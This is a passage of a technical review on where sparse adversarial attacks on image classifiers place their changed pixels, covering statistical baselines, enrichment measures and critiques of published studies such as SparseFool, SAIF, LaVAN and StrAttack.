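An attack's strength also affects the map, because a picture it cannot break contributes no successful set of changed pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared attacks on nine attack-resistant CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 20 pixels. Sigma-zero failed on 19% to 37% of the test pictures, and GRS failed on 3% to 12%. Part of that gap may arise because sigma-zero minimises the number of colour values it changes, not the number of pixels. A fair comparison of where two attacks place their pixels should use only pictures that both attacks broke.

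| Method | Built-in preference | What its locations can be used for |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Steep slopes towards a target class, in the chosen direction of change | Finding where brightening or darkening favours a particular class |
| One-pixel attack | Areas where neighbouring pixels have similar effects | Finding single weak points in fragile pictures |
| SparseFool | The steepest colour values near the boundary, whatever their remaining range | Quick surveys of many large pictures |
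| Carlini-Wagner L0 | Pixels that already matter when many pixels change slightly | Finding a small sufficient set, though not always the smallest |
| Label-only pruning | Places where the starting picture differs from the original | Studying networks that reveal only a label, with several starting pictures |
| CornerSearch, plain | Pixels that are powerful alone in an extreme colour | Mapping sensitivity over the whole picture, including flat background |
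| CornerSearch with sigma-map | Textured areas and diagonal edges | Studying changes that are hard to see, but not sensitivity to background |
| Sparse-RS | Pixels that do damage in many colours, plus idle pixels | Checking whether a pattern appears without gradients, after removing idle pixels |
| Sparse-PGD | High gradients, combined with random trial values | Large studies with several random starts |
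| Sigma-zero | Steep colour values with room for a large change | Finding small sets of colour values, merged into pixels afterwards |
| GRS | High predicted attack gain, checked against the actual loss | Studying attack-resistant networks, after removing idle pixels |
| Group-sparse attacks | Clusters that fit the chosen blocks | Finding sufficient regions, but not testing whether weak pixels cluster |

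## Measuring whether pixels fall on edges, objects, texture or background

An attack that changes 20 pixels will put some of them on the object by luck, and the larger the object, the more it will put there. To show that an attack favours a region, an analyst has to count the changed pixels in it and compare the count with what chance would produce. Many claims about location rest on looking instead. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, for example, describes its analysis of the features that SparseFool affects as visual. A count takes five steps:

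1. Compare the attacked picture with the clean one and list the changed pixels.
2. Label every pixel of the clean picture by region.
3. Work out what share of the changes each region would receive by chance.
4. Divide the observed share by the expected share, separately for each picture.
5. Average over pictures, and estimate the uncertainty from how much the pictures differ.

### Counting pixels and not colour values

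The rule that a pixel counts once if any of its colour values differs can be written as a formula, which Croce and Hein give for colour pictures:

γ(y − x) = Σ_i max_j 1[y_ij ≠ x_ij]

Here x is the clean image, y is the attacked one, i runs over the pixels and j over the three colour channels. The bracket equals 1 if the value changed and 0 otherwise.

Some papers count colour values and call them pixels. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, report 150,523 changed "pixels", or 99.99%, for a dense attack on an ImageNet photograph. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values. Their sparse results use the same unit. They report an average of 44 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 as 1.45% of the picture, which roughly fits its 3,072 colour values but not its 1,024 pixels. *LP-BFGS attack* (2022) makes the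 same mistake, reporting 1,000 changed pixels as 0.51% of a 256 by 256 colour picture, when 1,000 pixels would be 1.53%. Dividing the reported count by the reported percentage gives the total, which usually shows whether a paper counted pixels or colour values.

Other papers specify whether they count changes to pixels or to individual colour values. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) states that its L0 tests change each colour channel separately, and the attack by Heshmati and colleagues has separate settings for sparsity in colour values and in pixels.

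The share of changes that falls in a region also depends on whether we count pixels or colour values. If an attack changes five object pixels in all three colours and five background pixels in one colour each, the object contains 50% of the changed pixels but 75% of the changed colour values.

### Labelling objects, edges and texture

All labels should come from the clean picture. A white pixel painted on a blue sky creates an edge, so an edge detector run on the attacked picture would label that pixel as an edge. Small changes to a picture can also make a neural-network edge detector miss real edges and find edges that don't exist, as Cosgrove and Yuille (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*.

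The best label for an object is a segmentation mask, which marks every pixel as object or background. ImageNet-Segmentation, a dataset used in *Pixel Objectness* (2017), has masks for 4,276 pictures from 445 classes. For *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021), Wang, Chen and colleagues made their own masks. For CIFAR-10, they used GrabCut, an interactive tool, and adjusted each mask until it looked right. For ImageNet, they used U²-Net, a network that picks out the most eye-catching object, and inspected the masks by hand.

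"Foreground" can also mean different things. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines it either as the pixels of the object of interest, taken from a segmentation, or as the pixels where a model predicts that people will look. The second definition includes pixels with predicted values above the midpoint between the lowest and highest in the picture. In a photograph of a shirt, people may look mostly at the wearer's face, so this definition could put much of the shirt in the background.

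Bounding boxes take less work to draw than masks but overstate the object's area. Even a round object fills only 79% of its box. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew boxes on 18,574 photographs and tried to fit nearby objects of the same class into one box, which also includes the gaps between them. Some regions have no clear label. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) merges the masks of all objects of the relevant class and excludes areas where the dataset has only a box around a group. A location study can also exclude such areas, as long as it removes their pixels from both the count and the area.

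The Canny detector is a common choice for finding edges. As *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (2025) explains, it converts the image to greyscale, reduces noise, and measures the horizontal and vertical brightness gradients, G_x and G_y. The strength of an edge is G = √(G_x² + G_y²). The detector then thins each band of high G values to a line and applies two thresholds. Pixels above the upper threshold count as edges, and pixels between the two count only if they connect to a pixel above the upper threshold.

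Whether a pixel counts as lying on an edge depends on the edge detector and its thresholds, so a study should state both. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that the edge maps of a learned detector differ significantly from Canny's. *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality* (2020) lists changes in depth, surface orientation, material and lighting as causes of edges, so the border of a shadow on a lawn counts as an edge even though it doesn't outline an object.

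The analyst must also decide how close to an edge a pixel has to be to count as near it. One vertical line covers 3% of a 32 by 32 picture, but the band within two pixels of it covers 16%. In a busy picture, a band that wide can cover most of the area, and nearly every changed pixel will then count as near an edge. The share expected by chance has to be calculated with the same distance as the observed count.

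Texture is harder to define. One simple measure is the standard deviation of brightness in a small window around each pixel, such as 5 by 5, but a plain edge also scores highly. If 10 pixels in the window have a brightness of 0.8 and the other 15 have 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.29, although brightness is uniform on each side of the edge. Texture should therefore mean high local variation outside the edge band. For attacks that use the sigma-map, a high share of changes in textured areas follows from the attack's own rules.

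The labels "edge" and "object" overlap, because an object's outline is both. The overlap is large in a small image. If an object is a 10-by-10-pixel square, 64 of its 100 pixels lie within two pixels of its border. Separate figures for edges and objects would count those pixels twice. It is better to give each pixel exactly one label, such as object outline, object interior, background edge, background texture or flat background.

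### Enrichment and the case of 12 pixels out of 20

Enrichment is the share of changed pixels that fall in a region, divided by the share expected under a stated baseline. Suppose an object covers 30% of a picture and 12 of the 20 changed pixels fall on it. If every pixel were equally likely to change, the object would be expected to contain 30% of the changes. It contains 60%, so its enrichment is 2.0.

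However, objects tend to be near the middle of photographs, and an attack might favour the middle regardless of what is there. If a centre-weighted baseline puts 48% of the changes on the object, the enrichment is only 1.25.

If the pixels were independent, the probability of 12 or more hits would be

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ_{k=12}^{20} C(20, k) q^k (1 − q)^{20−k}

where q is the expected share. This is 0.0051 for q = 0.30, or about 1 in 200, and 0.198 for q = 0.48, or about 1 in 5. The same 12 pixels look like strong evidence against the first baseline and are unremarkable against the second.

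Enrichment is the observed share of changed pixels that fall in a region divided by the expected share, q, so it cannot exceed 1/q. Against a uniform baseline, an object that covers 30% of the picture can reach 3.3, but one that covers 80% can reach only 1.25, even if every changed pixel falls on it. A study should therefore report the observed and expected shares as well as their ratio.

A single figure for the object can also hide a different pattern. Suppose that a third of the object's area lies along its outline and that 10 of its 12 changed pixels fall there:

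| Region | Share of area | Changed pixels | Share of changes | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object outline | 10% | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Object interior | 20% | 2 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Background | 70% | 8 | 40% | 0.57 |

The object as a whole still has an enrichment of 2.0, but its interior received half as many changes as expected by chance. For this picture, it is more accurate to say that the attack favours outlines than that it favours the object.

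### Uniform, centre-weighted and matched baselines

Most baselines fit one formula. Give each pixel i a weight w_i, and let A be the set of pixels that the attack may change. The expected share of region R is then

q = Σ_{i in both R and A} w_i / Σ_{i in A} w_i

A uniform baseline sets every weight to 1, but it still depends on A. In the frame version of Sparse-RS, Croce and colleagues allow changes only to pixels on the picture's border, which make up 3% to 5% of the total. An object that covers 30% of the picture may cover none of them. The attack in *XSPA* (2026) changes pixels only within an X shape that its designers fixed in advance, so how much of the X crosses the object depends on the design and not on the network.

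Research on where people look in pictures shows why a centre baseline is needed. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) notes that, on some measures, a simple blob in the middle often predicts gaze better than models do, partly because of "photographer's bias", the habit of centring the subject. A central blob can also partly locate objects. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), class activation maps scored 62.4 on average on ImageNet, while a central blob that ignores the picture scored 48.9. Convolutional networks can also add a centre preference, since a 3 by 3 pixel filter covers an interior pixel from nine positions but a corner pixel from at most four.

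The weights can come from a central blob or from the data. A shuffled baseline takes the positions of the changed pixels in all the other pictures and lays them over this picture's mask. In gaze research, *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) warns that shuffling may penalise correct central predictions too heavily. The same can happen with attacks. If a network is sensitive to objects and most objects are central, the positions from other pictures will also be central, and the baseline will remove part of a real effect. A shuffled baseline therefore tests whether the changes follow this picture's object rather than the place where objects usually are. *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction* (2021) measures its models against both a uniform and a centre-biased baseline, and location studies would benefit from doing the same.

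A third kind of baseline allows for how far each pixel can move. Sparse attacks tend to push pixels to the limit. *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that about 90% of the altered pixels had extreme values. On a 0-to-1 scale, a black pixel can change by 1.0, but a mid-grey one by only 0.5. Suppose the object covers 30% of the picture and is black, while the background is mid-grey. If a pixel's chance of being changed is proportional to how far it can move, the object's expected share is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or 46%. If 12 of 20 changed pixels fall on the object, the enrichment is 1.3. With a mid-grey object on a white background, the expected share is 18% and the same 12 pixels give an enrichment of 3.4.

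The proportionality assumption may be wrong. A safer method is to pair each changed pixel with randomly chosen pixels from the same picture that have similar room to change, and count how many of these random pixels lie on the object.

### Why the picture is the unit of analysis

The probabilities of 0.0051 and 0.198 are correct only if the 20 pixels are independent draws. They aren't independent, because the attack selects them together for one picture and one network, and neighbouring pixels feed the same filters. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) tested the link between neighbouring pixels by moving successful one-pixel changes. The changes almost never worked at a random position, but they often still worked on one of the eight adjacent pixels. The paper concludes that the vulnerable parts are receptive fields, the patches of the picture that feed a unit in the network, rather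 than single pixels.

If the 20 changed pixels form five clusters of four, each entirely on or entirely off the object, then 12 pixels on the object amount to three clusters out of five. Under the uniform baseline, the probability of three or more clusters landing on the object is 0.163, compared with 0.0051 for 12 or more independent pixels. The enrichment is still 2.0, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

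Pixels changed in the same picture are not independent, so 200 pictures with 20 changed pixels each provide 200 observations, not 4,000. The analyst should subtract the expected share from the observed share for each picture, then average these differences. To get a confidence interval, the analyst can draw 200 pictures at random with replacement, recalculate the average, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval. For a significance test, the analyst can shuffle the sets of changed pixels between pictures, keeping each set whole so that its clusters stay intact.

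### Errors that create or hide enrichment

Papers that don't count where the changed pixels fall most often show hand-picked examples instead. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, observe that papers on gaze prediction may use a few anecdotal pictures to show off a model. Papers on sparse attacks do the same with changed pixels. Authors who show examples can draw them at random from the test set with no extra work.

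Pooling pictures with objects of different sizes can produce apparent enrichment even when no single picture shows any. Suppose an object covers 80% of one picture, and 32 of the attack's 40 changed pixels fall on it. In another picture, the object covers 10%, and 1 of 10 changed pixels falls on it. Both match the uniform baseline exactly. Pooled, however, 33 of the 50 changed pixels (66%) fall on objects, whose average area is 45%. This gives an enrichment of 1.47, because the picture with the larger object also received more changes.

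Counting only successful attacks leaves out the images on which the attack failed. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* includes both groups, and averages its maps of how a change spreads through the network separately for 318 successes and 682 failures. A location study can also include both groups by using, for each failure, the attempt that lowered the margin most.

The size of the budget also affects how informative the counts are. The LP-BFGS attack chooses its positions with an attribution method and then optimises their values. When it could change 1,000 colour values, it succeeded 97.6% of the time with its chosen positions and 94.7% with random ones. The gap was wider for smaller budgets. When random positions work almost as well, the chosen ones are weak evidence of where the network is vulnerable, so counts are most informative when the budget is barely large enough for the attack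 to succeed.

Weighting pixels by the size of their change measures a region's share of the total change rather than its share of the changed pixels. If the 12 object pixels each change by 0.2 and the 8 background pixels each change by 0.9, the object has 60% of the changed pixels but only 25% of the total change. Its enrichment against the uniform baseline drops from 2.0 to 0.83. The interpretability score also weights by magnitude, so it is not comparable with a count. A study can use either method if it states which one.

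### Published counts

Little published work reports where sparse attacks place their pixels as counts against a stated baseline. The closest relative is a measure for dense attacks called F2B, from Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*:

F2B(δ) = [Σ_i |δ_i| p_i / Σ_i p_i] / [Σ_i |δ_i| (1 − p_i) / Σ_i (1 − p_i)]

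Here δ_i is the change to pixel i and p_i is the estimated probability that the pixel belongs to the foreground. F2B divides the average change per foreground pixel by the average change per background pixel, so it corrects for area but not for centre bias. For attacks with an L2 penalty, it averaged 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.16 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban replaced the penalty with one based on a network's internal features, the averages fell to 1.42 and 1.06, so switching penalties alone moved the changes towards the background. F2B also differs from enrichment, and in the example of 12 out of 20 it is 3.5 if all 20 pixels change by the same amount.

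Wang and colleagues restricted one-pixel attacks to one region at a time and compared success rates over all attacked pictures, including those where the attack failed. On a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 43.4% of pictures when it could use any pixel, 41.6% when it could use only the foreground and 18.2% when it could use only the background. They conclude that the foreground is far more vulnerable, but they do not report how large the regions are, and a difference in area alone could produce a similar gap. For example, if the foreground covered 77% of each picture, and each picture that the unrestricted attack could break had two vulnerable pixels in random places, the foreground would contain at least one of them in 95% of those pictures and the background in 41%. The success rates over all pictures would then be 41% and 18%. Foregrounds in CIFAR-10 may well be smaller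 than that, but the areas are needed to tell whether foreground pixels are more vulnerable or just more numerous.

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) argued instead that attacks tend to be "agnostic to object location". As evidence, they show maps of the average position of changes for several attacks, including JSMA, next to the average position of objects. The maps give no counts, and they cannot show whether the changes follow the object in individual pictures, because an attack that changed pixels on the object in every picture could produce the same average map as one that always changed pixels where objects usually are.

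## What location studies have found

Sparse attacks often change pixels near the middle of the picture and on the main object, but most of the evidence comes from looking at examples or averaged maps, not from counting. The studies date mainly from 2018 to 2022, and nearly all used convolutional networks. The clearest count is of changed pixels at even and odd coordinates, which are unrelated to what the picture shows.

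### The centre of the picture

*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* averages maps from a ResNet, a common type of deep convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The maps from early layers show roughly where the changed pixels were, because the change has not yet spread far. These pixels were mostly near the centre in the 318 successful attacks, and further out and more evenly spread in the 682 failed ones.

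Vargas and Su identified this pattern by looking at the maps, not by counting coordinates. The failed attacks are also an imperfect comparison group. When no single pixel has much effect on the classifier's output, differential evolution has little to guide it, so its candidates may stay closer to their evenly spread starting positions. Part of the contrast could therefore come from how the search behaves on pictures that are hard to attack.

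Alatalo, Korpihalkola and colleagues (2021) tallied pixel coordinates in *Chromatic and spatial analysis of one-pixel attacks against an image classifier*. They attacked a modified ResNet-50 that estimates the probability that a 64 by 64 pixel image of breast tissue shows mitosis (cell division). They analysed 3,871 attacks that lowered a high probability to below 0.9 and 319 that raised a low one above 0.1. These thresholds are lenient, so some attacks may not have changed the label.

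| Positions | Number | Mean (x, y) | Standard deviation (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that hid mitosis | 3,871 | 32.4, 29.3 | 8.2, 8.6 |
| Attacks that faked mitosis | 319 | 31.6, 31.2 | 10.5, 10.8 |
| Pixels scattered evenly, for comparison | – | 31.5, 31.5 | 18.5, 18.5 |

Alatalo and colleagues cite the means and medians as evidence that the attacks cluster at the centre. The standard deviation is better evidence because it is about half of what even scattering would give, while the mean would be the same.

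Alatalo and colleagues suggest that the dataset's makers placed the relevant feature in the middle of each picture, so these figures cannot separate a preference for the centre from a preference for the feature. They also picked a few pictures by hand and tested every pixel in 140,608 colours, which took about 576 million runs of the network and five hours on one graphics processor per picture. This test is an almost complete measurement of attack gain, except that it uses the network's probability instead of the margin.

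In one image with mitosis, the most effective single change lowered the predicted probability of mitosis from 0.987 to 0.269, and every pixel with a meaningful effect lay inside a dark central spot. In an image without mitosis, the most effective change raised the probability from 0.091 to 0.864, apparently by making a dark central spot look bigger. In another image, which had no such spot, no change had a meaningful effect. These examples suggest that the location of the vulnerable pixels depends on the spot rather than the centre of the image, but they are only a handful of selected images. Most of the attacks that hid mitosis also used bright yellow, which changes a dark pixel more than the paler tissue around it, so pixels in the spot need to be compared with equally dark pixels elsewhere.

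### Rows, columns and patches

Alatalo and colleagues also found a checkerboard pattern. Of 5,343 attempts to hide mitosis, 5,334 (99.8%) ended on a pixel whose two coordinates were both even, as did 61.4% of the 80,725 attempts to fake mitosis. Only a quarter of all pixels meet that condition.

The researchers first suspected a mistake in their code but found none, and the exhaustive tests showed the same checkerboard. They think the pattern probably arises because some of the network's filters move two pixels at a time (a stride of two). In a filter three pixels wide, every second pixel in a row is then multiplied only by the middle weight, and the pixels in between are multiplied only by the two outer weights. The network can therefore be much more sensitive to one pixel than to its neighbour, even if both show the same tissue.

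This is a real property of the network, but it does not show which parts of the tissue the network uses. It should not bias a comparison between object and background, because even-numbered coordinates are spread uniformly over both. It does matter when comparing the exact pixels that two networks are sensitive to, since those pixels could differ only because the networks have different strides.

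*Exploring Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes one-pixel attacks on a small convolutional network that made no errors on a simple artificial task. The vulnerable pixels formed a highly regular pattern. The paper links these pixels to pictures close to the decision boundary and rules out the explanation that the changed pixel covered necessary information.

Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and process each patch as a unit, so a location study of a transformer should check whether the changed pixels line up with the patch grid. Two sparse attacks designed for transformers partly fix the positions in advance. The attack in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) changes the pixels with the highest saliency scores, up to 5,120 of them in the paper's example, which is the number of pixels in 20 patches of 16 by 16. The sparse version of *Patch-Fool* (2022)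 confines its changes to a single patch. The attack's design is therefore enough to explain why changes from the first attack would match a saliency map, or why changes from the second would form a cluster.

### Heads, faces and whole objects

The best-known claim about objects comes from SparseFool, which Modas and colleagues ran on 4,000 ImageNet photographs with four convolutional networks. It fooled the networks every time and changed 0.21% of the pixels on average, or about 105 in a 224 by 224 picture. They looked at some of the animal classes and found that the changes gathered loosely around the head. On CIFAR-10, with the smaller ResNet-18 network, the changes more often fell around the eyes, ears, nose and mouth. But in a picture only 32 pixels wide, these features can be a pixel or two apart, so it is hard to tell a change to the nose from a change to the head.

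Modas and colleagues show an image of a Chihuahua and one of an ostrich, each attacked on VGG-16, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161. The changed pixels surround the same general area on all three networks, but they are more concentrated on some networks than on others. A larger test on 4,000 photographs fits this pattern, since only 8% to 28% of the images altered to fool one network also fooled another. That result depends on the new pixel values as well as the positions.

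They also made a random attack that set a similar number of randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255, and it fooled the four networks on 10% to 18% of the photographs. SparseFool's choices clearly matter, but this control randomises both positions and values. Moving SparseFool's own values to random positions would test the positions alone. Modas's later thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, describes the link between the changed pixels and image features as "qualitative" and calls the attacked areas important "from a human perspective".

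Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, used a number instead. Their attack limits both how many colour values change and how far each can move, and they describe the pixels it selects as the most vulnerable in the picture. They compared the changes with ImageNet's bounding boxes, using a ResNet-50 and the score

Loc = |A ∩ S| / (|S| + |A outside S|)

where A is the set of changed pixels and S is the set of pixels in the box. SAIF scored 0.126 when any wrong label would do and 0.118 when it aimed at a particular one. SparseFool scored 0.006. Imtiaz and colleagues conclude that SAIF's changes correspond better to the object.

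The score does not support that conclusion, because it depends heavily on how many pixels an attack changes. Suppose the box covers 30% of a 299 by 299 picture, or about 26,820 pixels. An attack that changes 200 pixels, all inside the box, scores only 0.007, while an attack that changes 20,000 pixels at random puts about 6,000 of them inside and scores 0.147. SparseFool could therefore have scored low even if nearly all of its changes were on the object.

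SAIF's score of 0.126 is hard to explain if the attack changed only a few pixels. The paper gives the limit on changes for this test as 200 in one place and 2,000 in another. That score requires the box to cover less than 2% of the picture if 200 pixels changed, and at most 18% if 2,000 did. SAIF limits the sum of its mask values, not the number above zero, so without a final rounding step it could change more pixels than the stated limit. The paper could have avoided this problem by reporting enrichment.

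Imtiaz and colleagues also report that the target class affects where the attack changes pixels. When they tried to get an animal picture classified as another animal, the changes fell mostly on the face, but when the target was a class of objects, they usually fell on the body. This observation comes from looking at example pictures. If it holds more widely, a map that combines target classes will blur two different patterns.

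Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by restricting one-pixel attacks to the foreground or the background. The foreground attack on VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 succeeded more than twice as often as the background attack, and their other five networks showed the same direction:

| Network and data | Pictures attacked | Success, any pixel | Success, foreground only | Success, background only |
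|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 64 (12.8%) | 59 (11.8%) | 31 (6.2%) |
| NiN, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 105 (21.0%) | 96 (19.2%) | 49 (9.8%) |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 420 | 47 (11.2%) | 45 (10.7%) | 29 (6.9%) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 420 | 16 (3.8%) | 16 (3.8%) | 6 (1.4%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 420 | 15 (3.6%) | 13 (3.1%) | 4 (1.0%) |

The agreement across six networks is the strongest evidence that attacks succeed more easily on the foreground. But the last two rows are based on very few successful attacks, and none of the figures are adjusted for region size.

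The search adds to the size problem because Wang and colleagues drew the first 400 candidates from the whole picture and ignored any change outside the permitted region. A region covering 20% of the picture would get about 80 useful candidates in that round, and one covering 80% about 320. The search also missed some successful attacks. On VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, the success rate of background attacks fell from 51.4% with three pixels to 48.2% with five, although a five-pixel attack can do anything a three-pixel attack can. A random set of pixels as large as the foreground would be a fairer comparison. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) uses random pixels as a baseline in this way for its few-pixel attack, alongside separate attacks on the subject and the rest of the picture.

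### Outlines and other edges

The evidence in these studies that attacks change pixels near edges comes from individual pictures. Imtiaz and colleagues compared SAIF with other attacks on photographs of a leopard, a forklift and an albatross. They noticed that the other attacks made conspicuous changes around the leopard's face and on the outlines of the forklift and the albatross. They wanted to show that SAIF's changes are harder to see, so they were looking for changes that stand out. They did not measure how much of each picture lay near an outline.

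Alatalo and colleagues describe the edges of dark patches as another common place for successful attacks. Their detailed example, though, is a failed attack on a picture with a large dark spot, where changing any single pixel was not enough to change the classification. Changes in the middle of the spot had no effect. The few pixels with any effect lay on its edge, and the best of them lowered the probability of mitosis only from 0.99998 to 0.99979.

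Both observations are compatible with a preference for edges, but neither establishes one.

### Texture and flat areas

A white pixel is obvious on a plain wall but can be almost invisible in fur or leaves. Someone who looks for changed pixels in the attacked picture will therefore overestimate the share that lie in flat areas. Subtracting the clean picture from the attacked one avoids this error because it reveals every changed pixel, including those hidden by texture.

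Sparse attacks can change pixels in flat areas, so they don't need texture. In one of the pictures from Imtiaz and colleagues, SAIF's changes are slightly visible on a plain beige couch. The plain version of CornerSearch also changes pixels in uniform backgrounds. These examples don't show how often attacks change pixels in flat areas, or whether they do so more often than expected by chance.

### Attacks on the background

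In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) tested whether an attack confined to the background could succeed. They attacked the network Inception-v3 by placing a square of visible noise near the corners of ImageNet photographs, where it was least likely to cover the main object. The square measured 42 by 42 pixels in a photograph of 299 by 299, or 2% of the picture.

In the first experiment, each square of noise was made for one combination of picture, target class and position. The noise could take values outside the valid range for pixels. About three quarters of the attempts reached the target class with at least 90% confidence (the paper gives both 79% of 110 attempts and 75 out of 100). In 98% of attempts, the network no longer gave the original label. Moving a square by a single pixel restored the original label.

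Karmon and colleagues then trained one square for each of 14 target classes to work on many pictures and in many positions. They put these squares in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. When pixel values were limited to the valid range, the squares changed the label in 78.9% of cases and produced the target class in 74.1%. Without that limit, they changed every label. The result with valid values is a fairer comparison with ordinary sparse attacks.

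LaVAN shows that altering a small area away from the object can be enough to change the label. Karmon and colleagues chose the area themselves, so the paper does not show that a sparse attack would place its pixels there. The noise also covers far more pixels than most sparse attacks change, and those pixels are packed together, so they can form a picture. Many of the noise squares contain fur, eyes or other features of the target class.

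Karmon and colleagues also tested whether the network's gradients could be used to locate the noise. They changed the whole picture step by step to undo the error, then found the 42 by 42 window with the largest corrections. They report that this window very rarely overlapped the noise. For noise with valid values, the two overlapped in 0.6% to 0.7% of cases when they ranked windows by largest single correction, and in 5.2% to 5.4% when they ranked them by total correction. A window placed at random would overlap the corner square 2.6% of the time, so the overlap was below chance on the first measure and about twice chance on the second. A low overlap with a corner is partly expected because objects are usually central.

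Wang and colleagues changed far fewer pixels. On VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, changing five background pixels was enough to change the predicted label of 48.2% of the 500 pictures. When they ran nine such attacks on each picture, each aimed at a different wrong class, at least one reached its target on 66.8% of the pictures. The background was still harder to attack than the foreground.

Two broader claims about the background rest mainly on dense attacks, which change most or all of the picture. Prakash and colleagues state that attacks tend to ignore object location, based on average maps for seven attacks, of which only JSMA is sparse. They left out the one-pixel attack because it does not scale well to large pictures. They also cite a defence that stops some attacks by cropping the picture around the object and enlarging the result. This suggests that changes in the background contribute to those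 attacks, although resizing also alters the changes left on the object.

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports Ma and colleagues' finding that attacks tend to target areas outside the diseased regions. The apparent conflict with the dark spots that Alatalo and colleagues found may arise because the two studies used different attacks and different images. A dense attack can combine many weak effects across healthy tissue, while a one-pixel attack needs a pixel where a single change has a large effect.

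## Comparing attack locations with saliency maps

A saliency map describes how the network responds to a picture, unlike object masks and edge detectors, which describe only the picture. Several groups have therefore checked whether attacks change the pixels that a saliency map scores highly, and they treat a close match as a sign that the attack is "interpretable". The usual measure of this match depends heavily on how much of the picture the map marks and how many pixels the attack changes.

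### The interpretability score

Xu and colleagues introduced the measure together with their group-sparse attack, which they call StrAttack. They turn a saliency map into a mask B, which is 1 wherever the map exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere. The interpretability score of a change δ is then

IS(δ) = ‖B ∘ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

Here ∘ multiplies the mask and the change position by position, and ‖·‖₂ is the L2 norm, or Euclidean length. The score is 1 if the whole change lies inside the mask and 0 if none of it does.

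Squaring the score gives the share of the squared change that lies inside the mask. If all the changed pixels change by the same amount, this is the share of changed pixels inside the mask, so 12 pixels out of 20 give a score of √0.60, or 0.77. The square root makes small shares look larger, so 5 pixels out of 20 give a score of 0.50.

Large changes affect the score much more than small ones. If the 12 pixels inside the mask each change by 0.2 and the 8 outside each change by 0.9, the score drops from 0.77 to 0.26.

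Xu and colleagues calculated the score with two kinds of map. The first was the adversarial saliency map, which they simplified to use only the gradients of the target and true classes, because the full version is slow with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They tried thresholds between the 30th and 90th percentiles of the map, and StrAttack scored higher than Carlini and Wagner's dense L2 attack. They acknowledge that the improvement looks small, but point out that StrAttack changes far fewer pixels.

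The second map was the class activation map of the true class. StrAttack's average score over 500 ImageNet examples was 0.77, and the Carlini-Wagner attack's was 0.65. These scores correspond to about 59% and 42% of the squared change.

StrAttack is sparse only compared with a dense attack. StrAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack both always succeeded in the main ImageNet test, which used randomly chosen target classes. StrAttack changed about 20% of the colour values on average (52,328 of 268,203), and the Carlini-Wagner attack changed 98%. StrAttack's score may therefore not apply to attacks that change only a few pixels.

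### What random pixels would score

If an attack spread equal changes evenly over the picture, the share inside the mask would equal the mask's area, and the score would be the square root of that area. A mask that covers half the picture therefore gives about 0.71 by chance. Xu and colleagues do not state the threshold or the area of their class activation masks, so their scores are compatible with very different results:

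| Share of picture inside mask | Score for evenly spread changes | Enrichment if the score is 0.77 | Enrichment if the score is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 2.96 | 2.11 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 1.98 | 1.41 |
| 42% | 0.65 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.19 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Enrichment in this table refers to the squared change, not the number of pixels, and is approximate because it comes from squaring an average score. StrAttack strongly favoured the marked region if the masks covered 30% of the picture, but did no better than chance if they covered 60%.

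The two attacks can be compared without knowing the masks' area, provided that both used the same masks. The share of squared change inside the masks was about 1.4 times as large for StrAttack as for the Carlini-Wagner attack (0.77² / 0.65² = 1.40). Part of that advantage may come from StrAttack's group penalty, which removes weak blocks and leaves the strongest ones. If the strongest blocks of the Carlini-Wagner attack already lay inside the mask, deleting its weaker blocks would raise its score too.

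Xu and colleagues made a similar cut for another purpose, removing the smallest changes from the Carlini-Wagner examples until they had as many changed values as StrAttack's. Only 6.7% of the examples still worked, so most of them needed the small changes, even though these contribute little to the L2 norm.

The interpretability score can be high even when pixels outside the mask cause most of the drop in the margin. Suppose an attack on a linear classifier changes one pixel inside the mask by 0.5 and 100 pixels outside it by 0.03 each, and all of these pixels have equal weights. The score is 0.86, but the pixels outside the mask account for 86% of the drop in the margin. To find where an attack gets its effect, an analyst should weight each pixel by its effect on the margin.

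The chance level also depends on how many pixels change. If the mask covers half the picture, a single random pixel scores either 0 or 1 and averages 0.50. Two random pixels average 0.60, 20 average 0.70, and a dense change approaches 0.71. An average score of 0.60 is therefore above chance for one-pixel attacks but below chance for dense ones.

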